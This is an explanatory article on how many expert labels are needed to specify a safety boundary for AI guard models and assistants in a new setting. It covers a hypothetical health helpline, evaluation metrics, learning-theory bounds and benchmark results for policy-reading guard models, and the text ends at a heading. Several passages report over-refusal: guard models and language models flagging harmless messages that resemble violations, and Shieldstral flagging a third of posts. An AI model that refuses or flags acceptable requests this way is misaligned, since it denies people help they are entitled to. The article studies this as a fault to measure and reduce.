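# How little labelled data is needed to specify a safety boundary in a new context

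## What a safety boundary is, and why a new setting needs new labels

A safety boundary is the line between what an AI system should allow and what it should refuse, flag or pass to a person. A chatbot that gives medical information has one, as does software that removes posts from a social network. The boundary depends on the context, meaning the domain, organisation, platform, language community or culture whose norms apply. When an organisation moves a system into a new context, someone has to convey where the boundary is there.

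One way to specify a safety boundary is to write a policy that states what the system may let through and what it may not. Another is to supply labels. A label is one person's verdict on one case, and a case on the forbidden side of the boundary is called a violation, even if nobody has done anything wrong. On a medical helpline, for example, a message about heavy bleeding is a violation because the chatbot must not answer it alone. Labels are scarce because only people who know the local norms can give them. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* that Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month in India, had to take its labels from its own clinicians. The organisation's protocol defines what counts as an emergency, and its agreements with government partners forbid sending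 patient data to commercial labelling firms.

### The same message in two settings

A gardening group on Facebook ran into this problem with the word "hoe". *Hoe no! Facebook snafu spells trouble for gardening group*, an Associated Press story that The Independent ran in 2021, describes how a member answered a question about favourite weeding tools with "Push pull hoe!" and Facebook notified the group that the comment broke its rules on harassment and bullying. The company's software later disabled comments on another post for possible violence. One comment there was "Kill them all. Drown them in soapy water", and another called Japanese beetles jerks. The first would be a threat under a post about the neighbours. Elizabeth Licata, one of the moderators, could have supplied the correction the software needed, but for a long time she found no way to submit it.

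A current language model would probably interpret "hoe" correctly, since the rest of the page makes the meaning plain. Other cases depend on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medicine overdoses. If the business running the service has told Claude that it works with medical teams in intensive care, Claude should be more willing to answer. If the business has warned that users may be emotionally vulnerable, Claude should probably decline. If Claude is deployed as a coding assistant, it should hesitate and point to better sources. The user's words are the same each time, so no model could tell from them alone which response is right.

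Some safety boundaries apply in one country and hardly anywhere else. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes work with medical experts on a chatbot for pregnant women in India, where the law bans prenatal sex tests. One rule from this collaboration was that the chatbot must not speculate about the fetus's gender, which people in many other countries discuss casually.

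### Guard models and assistants

A guard model is a classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of another system against a policy. The assistant is the system that users talk to. Labelled data can be used for either. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI trains its assistants to respond safely and adds separate classifiers that screen their inputs and outputs.

A guard model only has to give a verdict on whether each message goes through. An assistant has to write something in either case, so the verdict that it should not have answered doesn't specify what it should have written instead, which might be a refusal, a partial answer or the number of a clinic. Training an assistant also changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whereas an operator can replace a guard model without changing the assistant.

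Traditional guard models learn a safety boundary from thousands of examples that developers have labelled according to a policy. The classifier never sees the policy itself and infers the boundary from what the examples in each class have in common, so changing the policy means retraining the model. Newer guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change it without retraining. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) calls this in-context policy guardrailing. However, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

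A guard model built around a fixed list of harms does badly on rules outside the list. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Qwen3Guard, a guard model of this type, on DynaBench, where each conversation comes with its own user-written rules. Qwen3Guard caught about 2% of the violations, while DynaGuard, which takes the rules as input, caught 67% to 69%. The comparison is a little unfair because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, many of DynaBench's rules resemble "Never use emojis", which no list of harms would contain. But on a second test, which Feng and colleagues built from records of AI agents carrying out tasks, Qwen3Guard still caught only 26% to 27%.

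The same paper illustrates why with an example in which the request, action and outcome stay identical, but a change in policy reverses the correct verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) extends the idea to images, with a score for cases where the picture stays the same but the correct decision changes. A guard model with one fixed boundary must get one case in each such pair wrong. This is why Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a fixed guard model in a new setting as both too permissive and too restrictive. Making the model uniformly stricter or laxer reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

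### Specifying and verifying

Specifying a boundary means conveying where the people in charge want it, and verifying it means showing that the system keeps to it. Both require labels, but for different kinds of cases. One well-chosen message may be enough to rule out a whole family of misreadings when specifying the boundary. Verification usually takes more work because testers need messages that resemble real traffic, played no part in building the system, and are numerous enough for rare failures to turn up.

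Noora Health's clinicians labelled 769 queries. The developers used 342 of them to refine the system's instructions and held back the other 427, more than half, for the final test of whether the system worked. The safety boundary itself came mainly from 231 rules that the clinical team wrote after studying real queries.

### A helpline with money for 500 labels

In a hypothetical example, a health helpline launches its chatbot in a new country and receives 100,000 messages a month. One per cent of them, 1,000 messages, should go to a nurse, and the chatbot can handle the rest. The helpline has money for 500 expert labels.

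A random sample of 500 messages would contain about five violations and 495 messages that the chatbot can handle. By chance, about one such sample in eight would contain two violations or fewer. Even with five violations, catching all of them instead of four would raise a guard model's measured catch rate from 80% to 100%.

Prevalence, the share of violations in real traffic, varies widely between services. Noora Health's system flagged 18.7% of 152,421 queries as emergencies. The chatbot of Jha and colleagues sent four of 781 real questions, about half a per cent, to its emergency templates. Both figures count what the software flagged, so they only roughly indicate how many emergencies there were.

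Suppose now that the invented helpline installs a guard model, and that it flags 1,600 messages in a month, half of them correctly.

| | Needs a nurse | Does not need a nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 98,200 | 98,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the guard model catches, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 800 of 1,600, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.62 here. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the guard model flags, here 800 of 99,000, or 0.8%. Accuracy is useless here because the guard model gives the right verdict on 99% of messages, and so would a model that never flagged anything.

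F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a helpline. Jagga and colleagues treat recall as their main safety measure, because a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm. On their 427 test queries, the system reached a recall of 0.81, a precision of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.70.

Over-refusal means refusing or flagging acceptable cases because they resemble violations. In one of Noora Health's false alarms, a woman in her fifth month of pregnancy asked what to do if there is swelling on a baby's lungs. The language model extracted "breathing difficulty" as though it were the mother's own symptom, so the message was classified as an emergency under the rules. Anthropic's list of behaviours it does not want from Claude includes the same fault, judging a request harmful from its superficial features. The false positive rate can hide over-refusal. Most of the helpline's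 99,000 acceptable messages look nothing like emergencies, so a guard model could flag nearly every harmless question about bleeding and still have a rate of 0.8%. To detect over-refusal, testers have to look at the acceptable messages that resemble emergencies.

Precision also transfers poorly between settings because it depends on prevalence. Jha and colleagues tested their chatbot's emergency routing on 150 questions generated from expert-written patient profiles. The system caught 78 of 90 emergencies and wrongly escalated 9 of the 60 other questions, for a recall of 87%, a precision of 90% and a false positive rate of 15%. With the same recall and false positive rate, the invented helpline would get about 870 correct flags a month and 14,850 wrong ones. Precision would fall below 6%, and the nurses would soon stop reading the flags.

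### When the judges disagree

All of these measures treat the labels as correct, but competent people sometimes disagree about a label. When violations are rare, raw agreement between two judges is a poor measure of how reliable their labels are. Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 helpline messages and flag 20 each, with 10 in common. They disagree on 20 messages and agree on 980, or 98%. But two judges who each flagged 20 messages at random would still agree on about 96% on average. The chance that both flag a given message is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the chance that both pass it is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, for a total of 0.9608.

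Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so these two judges are only about halfway between chance and perfect. That fits with each of them rejecting half of the other's flags. Noora Health's two clinicians agreed on just 83% of queries but had a higher kappa of 0.626. About a third of those queries were emergencies, so the clinicians would have agreed by chance much less often than the judges would.

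A low kappa can come from haste or a vague policy, both of which can be fixed, but sometimes the community itself is divided. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and norms, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found that annotators disagreed about criticism of Thailand's royal family. Criticising the family is not illegal, though insulting it has legal consequences, and some Thais find even criticism inappropriate. The researchers added a third label, "sensitive", for such cases. A third label does not always settle what a helpline should do when it has to choose between answering and calling a nurse.

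### What pretraining supplies

Five hundred labels would be far too few to train a classifier from scratch. The classifier would have to learn from them what bleeding is, that "bleeding ho rahi hai" in romanised Hindi describes it, and that a cousin's bleeding last year is not an emergency today, all before it could learn where the helpline draws the line. A language model pretrained on a large body of text already has these concepts, so the labels need only show which of the many lines it could draw is the one the helpline wants. For instance, Noora Health's rules treat reduced fetal movement as an emergency in the second and third trimesters of pregnancy but not in the first. If a model can already tell trimesters apart, a few labels on either side of that line might be enough to convey it. Learning theory quantifies this intuition.

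There is good evidence that prior knowledge can substitute for labels. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) adapted a 62-billion-parameter model with 80 labels. On a test of offensive chat messages, it outperformed BERT, a far smaller model, fine-tuned on 24,000 labels. BERT also had some pretraining, so the result is evidence that more prior knowledge helps compared with less.

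The argument holds only as far as the concepts are already there, and much of the disagreement over how many labels a new setting needs is about how far they are. Tasawong and colleagues scored guard models and general language models on how well they separate harmful prompts from the rest, using a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. When the prompts involved local taboos instead of general harms, the average score fell by about 36 points out of 100, and the fall was almost the same in English as in the region's own languages. Changing the language alone lowered the score by only about six points. *TWGuard* (2026), a guard model tuned for Taiwan, is based on the same distinction, that a model can support a language and still be unreliable where people speak it.

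Part of the 36-point fall arises because harmful prompts made up about 22% of the taboo set and 58% of the general one. A measure built on precision drops when violations get rarer, even if the model is no worse. That effect is less likely to explain the results of a second experiment, in which Tasawong and colleagues added an instruction to consider the norms of the country in question. On prompts in the region's languages, the score of Gemma-SEA-LION-v4, whose pretraining included a great deal of Southeast Asian text, rose by 7.3 points, while Llama 3.3's fell by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5. When the models judged responses instead of prompts, all three scores rose, the regional model's the most. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well have better knowledge of the region, but a helpline would have to test that for its own country before relying on a short instruction and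 a few labels.

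## How few labels can be enough in theory

Learning theory treats labelling as a process of elimination. Before the experts label any cases, many candidate rules could be the one the helpline wants. Each label eliminates every candidate that classifies that case differently. If a nurse says that light bleeding in the second month needs her attention, that label eliminates every candidate that would have let the chatbot answer. The number of labels the helpline needs depends on how many candidates there were at the start, how many each label eliminates, and how close the surviving rule has to be to the right one.

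### Labels on random cases

Suppose the candidates form a finite list H of length |H|, and the right rule is somewhere on it. The helpline labels m random messages from its own traffic and adopts any candidate that fits all of them. The following number of labels is enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the largest share of future messages on which the helpline will tolerate a wrong verdict from the adopted rule. δ is the risk it accepts that an unlucky sample will leave it with a rule whose error rate is above ε, and ln is the natural logarithm.

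A rule that is wrong on more than ε of the traffic fits one random label with a probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m labels with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m labels is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

With 1,000 candidates and both ε and δ at 0.05, the bound is (6.91 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 198 labels. If a written policy leaves only 8 candidates, the bound falls to about 102. Eliminating more than 99% of the candidates reduces the number of labels by just under half because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the same reason, a million candidates would require only 138 more labels than a thousand. The bound is much more sensitive to accuracy, since halving ε doubles the number of labels.

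About 60 of the labels come from the ln(1/δ)/ε term, which does not depend on the number of candidate rules. It takes that many labels on randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of exposing a single rule that is wrong 5% of the time. An organisation whose policy left no doubt about the rule would still need them if it wanted to check the rule against its experts' verdicts.

An error of 5% is also far too high for the helpline, where a rule that never flags anything has an error of only 1%. To be sure of catching at least 80% of violations, the helpline would have to set ε to 0.002, which raises the bound to about 4,950 labels for 1,000 candidates and 2,540 for 8. With 8 candidates left, labelling 500 randomly chosen examples guarantees an error of at most about 1%, which is no better than never flagging.

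### Three ways to find a threshold

Fewer labels are enough when someone chooses which cases to label. If half the remaining candidate boundaries always classified the next case as safe and the other half as unsafe, each label would eliminate half of them, so 3 labels would be enough for 8 candidates and 10 for 1,000. Active learning is meant to get close to this by letting the current model help choose which cases people label next.

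It works best when the boundary is a single threshold. Suppose the helpline gets questions about babies with a fever, and every baby above some temperature should go to a nurse. The helpline will learn that temperature from the experts' verdicts, and it wants to misclassify at most 1% of these messages.

If experts label randomly chosen messages, the system could set its threshold at the lowest temperature in any message they sent to a nurse. The error is more than 1% only if the sample included none of the 1% of messages just above the true threshold. With 300 labelled messages, the chance of that is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

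With binary search, the experts label the message in the middle of the range, and their verdict shows which half contains the threshold. They then repeat this with that half, and so on. After 7 labels, they have narrowed the threshold's location to 1/128 of the messages, or less than 1%. Binary search saves more labels as the required accuracy increases. The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* (2011) that if random labelling takes a million labels, binary search takes about 20.

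Someone who already knows the threshold can teach it with only 2 labels, one just below it and one just above. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use this example to distinguish teaching from learning. Two labels are enough at any level of accuracy, because the teacher can make the result more accurate by picking cases that are closer together. Two nearly identical cases on opposite sides of the boundary are a contrast pair.

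### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined a measure of how few labels a teacher can manage with. For each candidate rule, take the smallest set of labelled cases that fits this rule and no other candidate. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the candidate that needs the largest one:

TD(H) = max over h in H of (the fewest labelled cases that only h fits)

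For thresholds, the teaching dimension is 2, because a teacher who knows the rule can specify it with a contrast pair, two cases just either side of the boundary. The teaching dimension is also a lower limit for anyone who has to discover the rule by asking questions. If the answers pin down the rule, a teacher could have presented the same cases from the start. The teacher usually needs far fewer, because picking the contrast pair requires knowing where the boundary is. Many experts don't know where their own boundary is. A nurse may recognise every emergency she sees without having worked out at which temperature she starts to worry. She can give clear examples on both sides, but she would have to search for the contrast pair, much as the software does.

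Contrast pairs also work for rules with several conditions. Suppose software can detect 50 features in a message, and the rule is to call a nurse when a particular set of them appears together, such as "bleeding", "heavy" and "happening now". Goldman and Kearns proved that a teacher needs one more label than there are conditions, so four here. The teacher shows one message with only these three features, which goes to a nurse, and three messages that each lack one of them, which do not: light bleeding now, heavy bleeding last year, and heavy sweating now. Each of these three forms a contrast pair with the first message and shows that the missing condition is necessary. If the rule could also require a feature to be absent, the teacher would need a fifth label.

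There are 2^50 possible rules of this kind, so the bound for random labels is about 753 at 5% error. Someone who can choose which messages to have labelled needs 50 labels. They can start from an imaginary message with all 50 features and remove one at a time to see whether the verdict changes. But no patient has sent such a message. Dasgupta warns in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004) that people can find artificial queries bewildering to classify.

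Some very simple rules take many labels to teach. Suppose women ask the helpline about 40 foods, and either all are safe in pregnancy or exactly one is not. If all 40 are safe, the teacher has to label every one, since any unlabelled food might be the exception. Goldman and Kearns showed that the difficulty comes entirely from the "no exceptions" rule. Once a policy states that exactly one food is unsafe, a single label identifies it, so a sentence of policy can replace dozens of labels that even a perfect teacher would otherwise need.

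The table compares these examples. The figures for random labels are for 95% confidence and assume that women ask about all 40 foods equally often.

| What the labels must convey | Random cases | Cases chosen by asking | Cases chosen by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold, to within 1% | 300 | 7 | 2 |
| Three conditions out of 50 features | 753 (for 5% error) | 50 | 4 |
| Which one of 40 foods is unsafe | about 120 | up to 39 | 1 |
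| That none of the 40 is unsafe, when one might be | about 260 | 40 | 40 |

### Where choosing cases stops helping

The foods are a bad case for active learning because almost every answer eliminates only one possibility. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) shows that the same thing can happen with ordinary geometric boundaries. In his example, the cases lie around a circle, and each candidate rule is a straight line across it with the violations on one side. If the line leaves a good share of the cases on each side, a few random labels will turn up both an acceptable case and a violation, and binary search then finds the two points where the line crosses the circle. But suppose the line cuts off a sliver with only 1% of the cases. 100 such slivers fit side by side around the circle, and a label on an acceptable case eliminates only one of them. The software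 has to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one, however cleverly it chooses.

Dasgupta's 2004 paper analysed the strategy of always labelling the case on which the remaining candidates are most evenly split. If all candidates are equally likely, this strategy needs on average at most 4 ln|H| times as many labels as the best possible strategy, where |H| is the number of candidates. That guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 28 for 1,000 candidates. The larger problem is that for some sets of candidates, even the best strategy has to label a fixed share of all the cases.

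*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), by Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang, shows how general the pattern is. Their "star number" is the size of the largest set of cases for which a central rule exists and, for each case, another rule differs from it on that case alone. The foods form a star of size 40, with "all safe" as the central rule. As Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, the star number determines whether choosing from a pool of existing cases can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed when labels are free of error. If the star number is finite, the number of labels grows with log(1/ε), so cutting the error rate ε tenfold adds a fixed number of labels. If it is infinite, the same improvement can require about ten times as many labels.

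Wang and Dughmi also consider software that may invent cases instead of choosing them from the pool. For straight lines in two dimensions, this restores the exponential saving. An invented case can lie off the circle, where its label helps to show the direction of the line, so binary search becomes possible again. For violations that occupy one short interval on a scale, inventing cases doesn't help, because a case outside the interval doesn't show where the interval is. A helpline's rules probably include both kinds of boundary. An exaggerated description of bleeding may help to locate a boundary based on severity, but exaggerating the description of a food would not reveal which of the 40 is unsafe.

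### Finding the first violation

Rare violations cause the same problem in practice. If their prevalence is p, the chance that m random messages contain none is (1 − p)^m. This drops to 5% when m is about 3/p, because ln 20 is about 3. At the helpline's prevalence of 1%, it takes about 300 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. At 0.5%, roughly the rate at which Jha and colleagues' chatbot used its emergency templates, it takes about 600.

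The rule applies separately to each kind of violation. If one type of emergency accounts for a twentieth of the helpline's violations, its prevalence is 0.05%, and finding an example takes about 6,000 random labels. A random sample of 500 would contain no examples of it 78% of the time, and a boundary fitted to that sample could be wrong about every such case.

Once the software has found a violation, choosing which examples to label becomes useful again. In Dasgupta's circle, if the sliver covers 1% of the traffic, the software needs about 300 random labels to be fairly sure of hitting it, but then only about 20 chosen ones to locate both ends to within 0.1% of the traffic. Reaching the same precision with random labels alone would take about 3,700.

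With more dimensions, one violation may not be enough. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) studies flat boundaries in d dimensions, with cases that follow a bell-shaped distribution. If a fraction p of cases fall on the rare side, finding the first of them takes about 1/p labels. In many dimensions, that case gives little indication of where the next one lies, so each further one also takes about 1/p labels. The software needs about d of them, which brings the total to roughly d/p. That is close to what random labelling would need, unless the pool of unlabelled cases is astronomically large.

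The same paper shows that the 1/p term disappears if the software can invent cases and already has a few rare examples from an existing dataset. The number of labels needed then grows with d and only slowly with the accuracy required, which makes this the most useful result here for anyone who can label only a few cases. For the helpline, it suggests that a few real emergencies from a clinic's records could replace hundreds of random labels, although real messages do not follow a bell curve.

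Active choice can also produce a less accurate threshold than random labelling. In an example from *Two faces of active learning*, the cases fall into four groups along a line, and the two outer groups hold 90% of them. A small random sample is likely to come from the outer groups alone. Software that then keeps choosing the case nearest its current threshold can use all its labels inside one of the small groups and never label a case in the other, which it misclassifies with high confidence. Its error then stays at 5% however many labels it gets, although a different threshold would have an error of 2.5%.

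A more cautious method avoids this trap by skipping a case only when all the remaining candidates agree on it. When there is no noise, the number of labels it needs grows roughly with θ × d × ln(1/ε). The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible combination. Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, θ, compares the share of cases still in dispute with how far the remaining candidates are from the best one. It is 2 for thresholds, but for intervals it grows without limit as the interval shrinks, so rare violations are a problem for this method too.

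### Wrong and disputed labels

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. Binary search depends on this, since one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half for good. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all 7 answers in the fever example are right only 48% of the time. Asking five experts about each case and taking the majority answer raises this to about 94%. That takes 35 labels in total, still far fewer than 300.

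Repetition works here because the mistakes are independent and equally likely everywhere. Competent experts may be evenly split on cases close to the boundary, and asking more of them then does not make the verdict more certain. Dasgupta calls random mistakes a benign form of noise, but mistakes concentrated near the boundary are hard for active learning because its questions end up there.

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved a worst-case lower bound on the number of labels needed. Suppose the helpline wants a rule whose error is at most η + ε, where η is the noise rate, here the share of cases on which even the best candidate contradicts the label. For any set of candidates and any η larger than ε, active learning needs at least about η²/ε² labels on some distribution of cases. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) strengthened this bound to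 dη²/ε², up to a constant factor.

Noora Health's two clinicians disagreed on 17% of queries, so a noise rate of 10% is plausible. For the helpline to come within one percentage point of the best rule, η²/ε² is (0.10/0.01)² = 100, and within half a point it is 400. Both figures must be multiplied by d. The corresponding limit for random labels is dη/ε², which is ten times as high at this noise rate. Active choice may therefore still save nine labels in ten, but the saving no longer grows with the accuracy required, as it did with binary search.

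Kääriäinen's limit applies when only the noise rate is known. Active learning can do better if the noise decreases in a regular way with distance from the boundary. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* shows that under a standard condition of this type, the best active method needs fewer labels than the best passive one for every set of candidates with a finite VC dimension, except at extreme values of the noise parameters. Disputed labels therefore reduce the advantage of choosing cases well, often severely, but rarely remove it.

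### What changes with a pretrained model

The bound for random labels assumes that the right rule is on the list, that the labelled messages come from the same traffic as future ones, and that the software drops any rule a label contradicts. None of these assumptions is safe for a language model. The right rule may depend on a local taboo that the model has no concept of. A model with labelled cases in its prompt does not work through a list of rules, and it may contradict one of those labels in its next verdict.

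It isn't clear what to count as a candidate. Mozes and colleagues adapted a 62-billion-parameter model and got good results with 80 labels. If every possible setting of that model's parameters were a candidate, at 16 bits per parameter, the bound would be about 14 trillion labels for a 5% error. Their result doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound only gives a number of labels that is enough, but counting parameters doesn't explain why small datasets work.

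It is more accurate to say that pretraining gives the candidates unequal weights. Suppose the weights are fixed before any labels arrive and sum to 1, and the software adopts the heaviest candidate that fits all the labels. The earlier calculation then applies with ln(1/w) in place of ln|H|, where w is the weight of the right rule. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, w is 1/1,000 and 198 labels are again enough. If the right rule has a weight of one half, about 74 labels are enough, and if it has a weight of one in a million, about 336 are. Dasgupta's 2004 paper calls such weights "opportunistic priors" and notes that they give excellent error bounds when they favour the right rule and worse bounds than usual when they favour a wrong one.

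A rule against threats probably has a high weight in any large model, and a rule about a regional taboo may have a very low one. But nobody can read these weights from a model, so a helpline can't use the formula to work out in advance how many labels it will need.

The same uncertainty affects teaching. Goldman and Kearns required the teacher's cases to work for any learner that fits the labels, but a pretrained model is more likely to learn some of the rules that fit than others. Zhu and colleagues give a small example in which a teacher tries to teach a line with a slope of 1 to an algorithm that shrinks all slopes towards zero. The teacher exaggerates the example to compensate but underestimates the shrinkage, so the algorithm learns a slope of 2/3. They suggest that such a teacher should teach a few cases, check what the learner predicts for a new one and use the result to decide what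 to teach next.

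## Writing the rule first and finding what it leaves open

An organisation with a written policy can start with no labels. It gives the policy to a capable language model, runs the model on messages from the new setting and looks at what the model gets wrong. Experts then only have to label the cases that the policy and the model's background knowledge do not settle. The number of these cases depends mostly on how detailed the policy is and whether the model applies it.

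### A policy and no examples

Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation decisions are public, is a good place to test this. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) built ModerationBench from 4,000 Bluesky posts. A thousand are a random sample of all posts. Another thousand are posts that Bluesky had moderated, spread evenly over nine labels such as "porn", "threat" and "rude". A further thousand closely resemble the moderated posts, but Bluesky had not moderated them. The rest come from verified accounts of organisations such as newspapers and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled most of their disagreements, although none of them was an expert moderator.

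The researchers split Bluesky's policy into definitions of the labels (242 words), the reasons behind them (1,574 words) and detailed rules for applying them (1,198 words). Bluesky does not publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers assembled the detailed rules themselves, mainly from Bluesky's transparency report and the documentation of the image-recognition service it uses. They gave each model the definitions alone, then the definitions with the reasons, with the rules, and with both.

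The detailed rules helped every model, raising F1 on the random posts by up to 25% and roughly halving the share of posts flagged. The reasons helped less, and two models flagged more posts when given them. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human judges did, because the definitions leave out exceptions. The definition of "rude", for example, covers crude language, which would include swearing about a late train. One of the detailed rules exempts crude language about a situation, object or experience. For the labels that depend most on judgement, the detailed rules consist mostly of exceptions like this one.

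With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. The published recall figures correspond to only 24 violations in the random sample, of which Gemini caught 16 and Bluesky's system 3. Gemini also flagged about 13 acceptable posts. It did better on the posts that resembled moderated ones, with an F1 of 0.83, partly because about 35% of those posts were violations. It flagged none of the organisations' posts.

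This is a strong result for a model that saw no labelled examples, but a helpline could not accept a system that misses a third of its emergencies. The errors could occur because the policy leaves cases open or because the model does not follow it.

### Guard models that read the policy

Guard models that read a policy, such as DynaGuard, return a verdict and sometimes the number of the rule the message breaks. Developers train these models on many different policies so that they cannot predict the right verdict from the message alone.

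When a guard model is trained on one fixed list of harms, the same cue always leads to the same verdict, so the model can learn to block every picture of a weapon without reading any rule about weapons. An operator can still put a new policy in the model's prompt, but its training has done little to teach it to use one.

For example, Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 4, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts with its own list of harms, and 0.24 when Majumdar and colleagues replaced that list with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta made it from, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Even with Bluesky's definition of rudeness in its prompt, Llama Guard often let through insults aimed at particular people.

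*PolicyShiftGuard* measures the same weakness more directly by keeping the image fixed and changing the policy. Its benchmark contains 2,000 test cases built from 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and a violation under others. A nude figure in a medical textbook may pass a policy for medical education and fail one for a family service. A model gets credit for a pair of cases only if both verdicts are right, so random guessing would score about 25%. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%, so it nearly always gave the same verdict under both policies. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6%.

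The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 72.1%. They used contrast pairs, each with the same image under one policy that permits it and another that forbids it. The training objective compares the model's "unsafe" scores under the two policies and pushes the score higher under the one that forbids the image. Further training on the pairs without this comparison lowered the model's average F1 from 72.9 to 59.2, while training with it raised F1 to 76.9. On policies it had not seen in training, the model was still better than Gemini at changing its verdict when the policy changed, but its F1 was lower, at 67 against 74. People scored 91 on the same cases.

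Training a guard model on many policies does not guarantee that its verdicts will follow the policy it is given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took messages that broke a rule and deleted just that rule from the policy. The messages were now acceptable, so the verdict should have changed. The 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. A model that rarely flags anything could score well on this test, which may inflate the result for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, whose F1 with the complete policy was only 27%. The comparison is fairer with reasoning, because Qwen3-4B's F1 was then 55%, close to DynaGuard's 57%.

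Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, which should make no difference, and DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. They were developing a rival guard model, so they had an interest in finding such faults. But anyone can repeat both checks on their own policy with a few known violations, and doing so would be sensible before blaming the policy for a model's errors.

A guard model that accepts any policy can also set the boundary in the wrong place. Shieldstral, a small model trained to work with changing policies, caught 96% of the violations among the random Bluesky posts but flagged 34% of all the posts. Majumdar and colleagues had it check each post against ten labels separately and counted the post as unsafe if any score reached 0.5, which gave every acceptable post ten chances to be wrongly flagged.

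### Precedents in place of rules

Instead of rules, an organisation can show the model precedents, which are earlier cases with the decisions on them. Majumdar and colleagues compare using rules to civil law, which relies on codified rules, and using precedents to common law, which relies on past rulings. For the precedent approach, they gave the models ten precedents for each of Bluesky's nine labels and ten safe posts, 100 examples in all. They also gave the models the label definitions, but not the reasons or the detailed rules.

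The researchers chose the precedents in three ways. The first was to pick them at random. The second was to use prototypes, the posts closest to the average of all posts with the same label. The third was to pick, for each post, the precedents most similar to it. Most models did best with prototypes. The table compares prototypes with the full policy on the random posts.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
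|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prototypes | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, prototypes | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prototypes | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The difference between Gemini's F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.59 is a single false alarm, so a hundred well-chosen precedents worked about as well as 2,800 words of reasons and rules. Gemma 4's results changed more than its F1 scores suggest. With the precedents, it caught 22 of the 24 violations instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from about 22 to 49. A helpline more worried about missing emergencies than wasting nurses' time might choose the precedents despite their lower F1.

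The precedents were much more expensive to use. Running Gemini on the whole benchmark cost $41 with the full policy and $113 with prototypes, while the cost for GPT-5.6 Terra rose from $63 to $2,001. Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own machines, took about 6.5 times as long per post. Google's filters also blocked 11.4% of Gemini's requests about moderated posts when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained only instructions. Many of the precedents included pictures, so the extra cost would probably be smaller for a service that handles only text.

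Similar precedents raised the false positive rate on random posts to 28.7%, averaged over ten models, compared with 17.2% for randomly chosen precedents and 13.6% for prototypes. The "rude" label accounted for much of the increase, with 1,247 false alarms across the models instead of 523. With similar precedents, Llama 4 Scout flagged 31% of the posts from newspapers, universities and other organisations, none of which were violations. Gemini was again the exception and never flagged more than 6% of the random posts.

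### When similar precedents help

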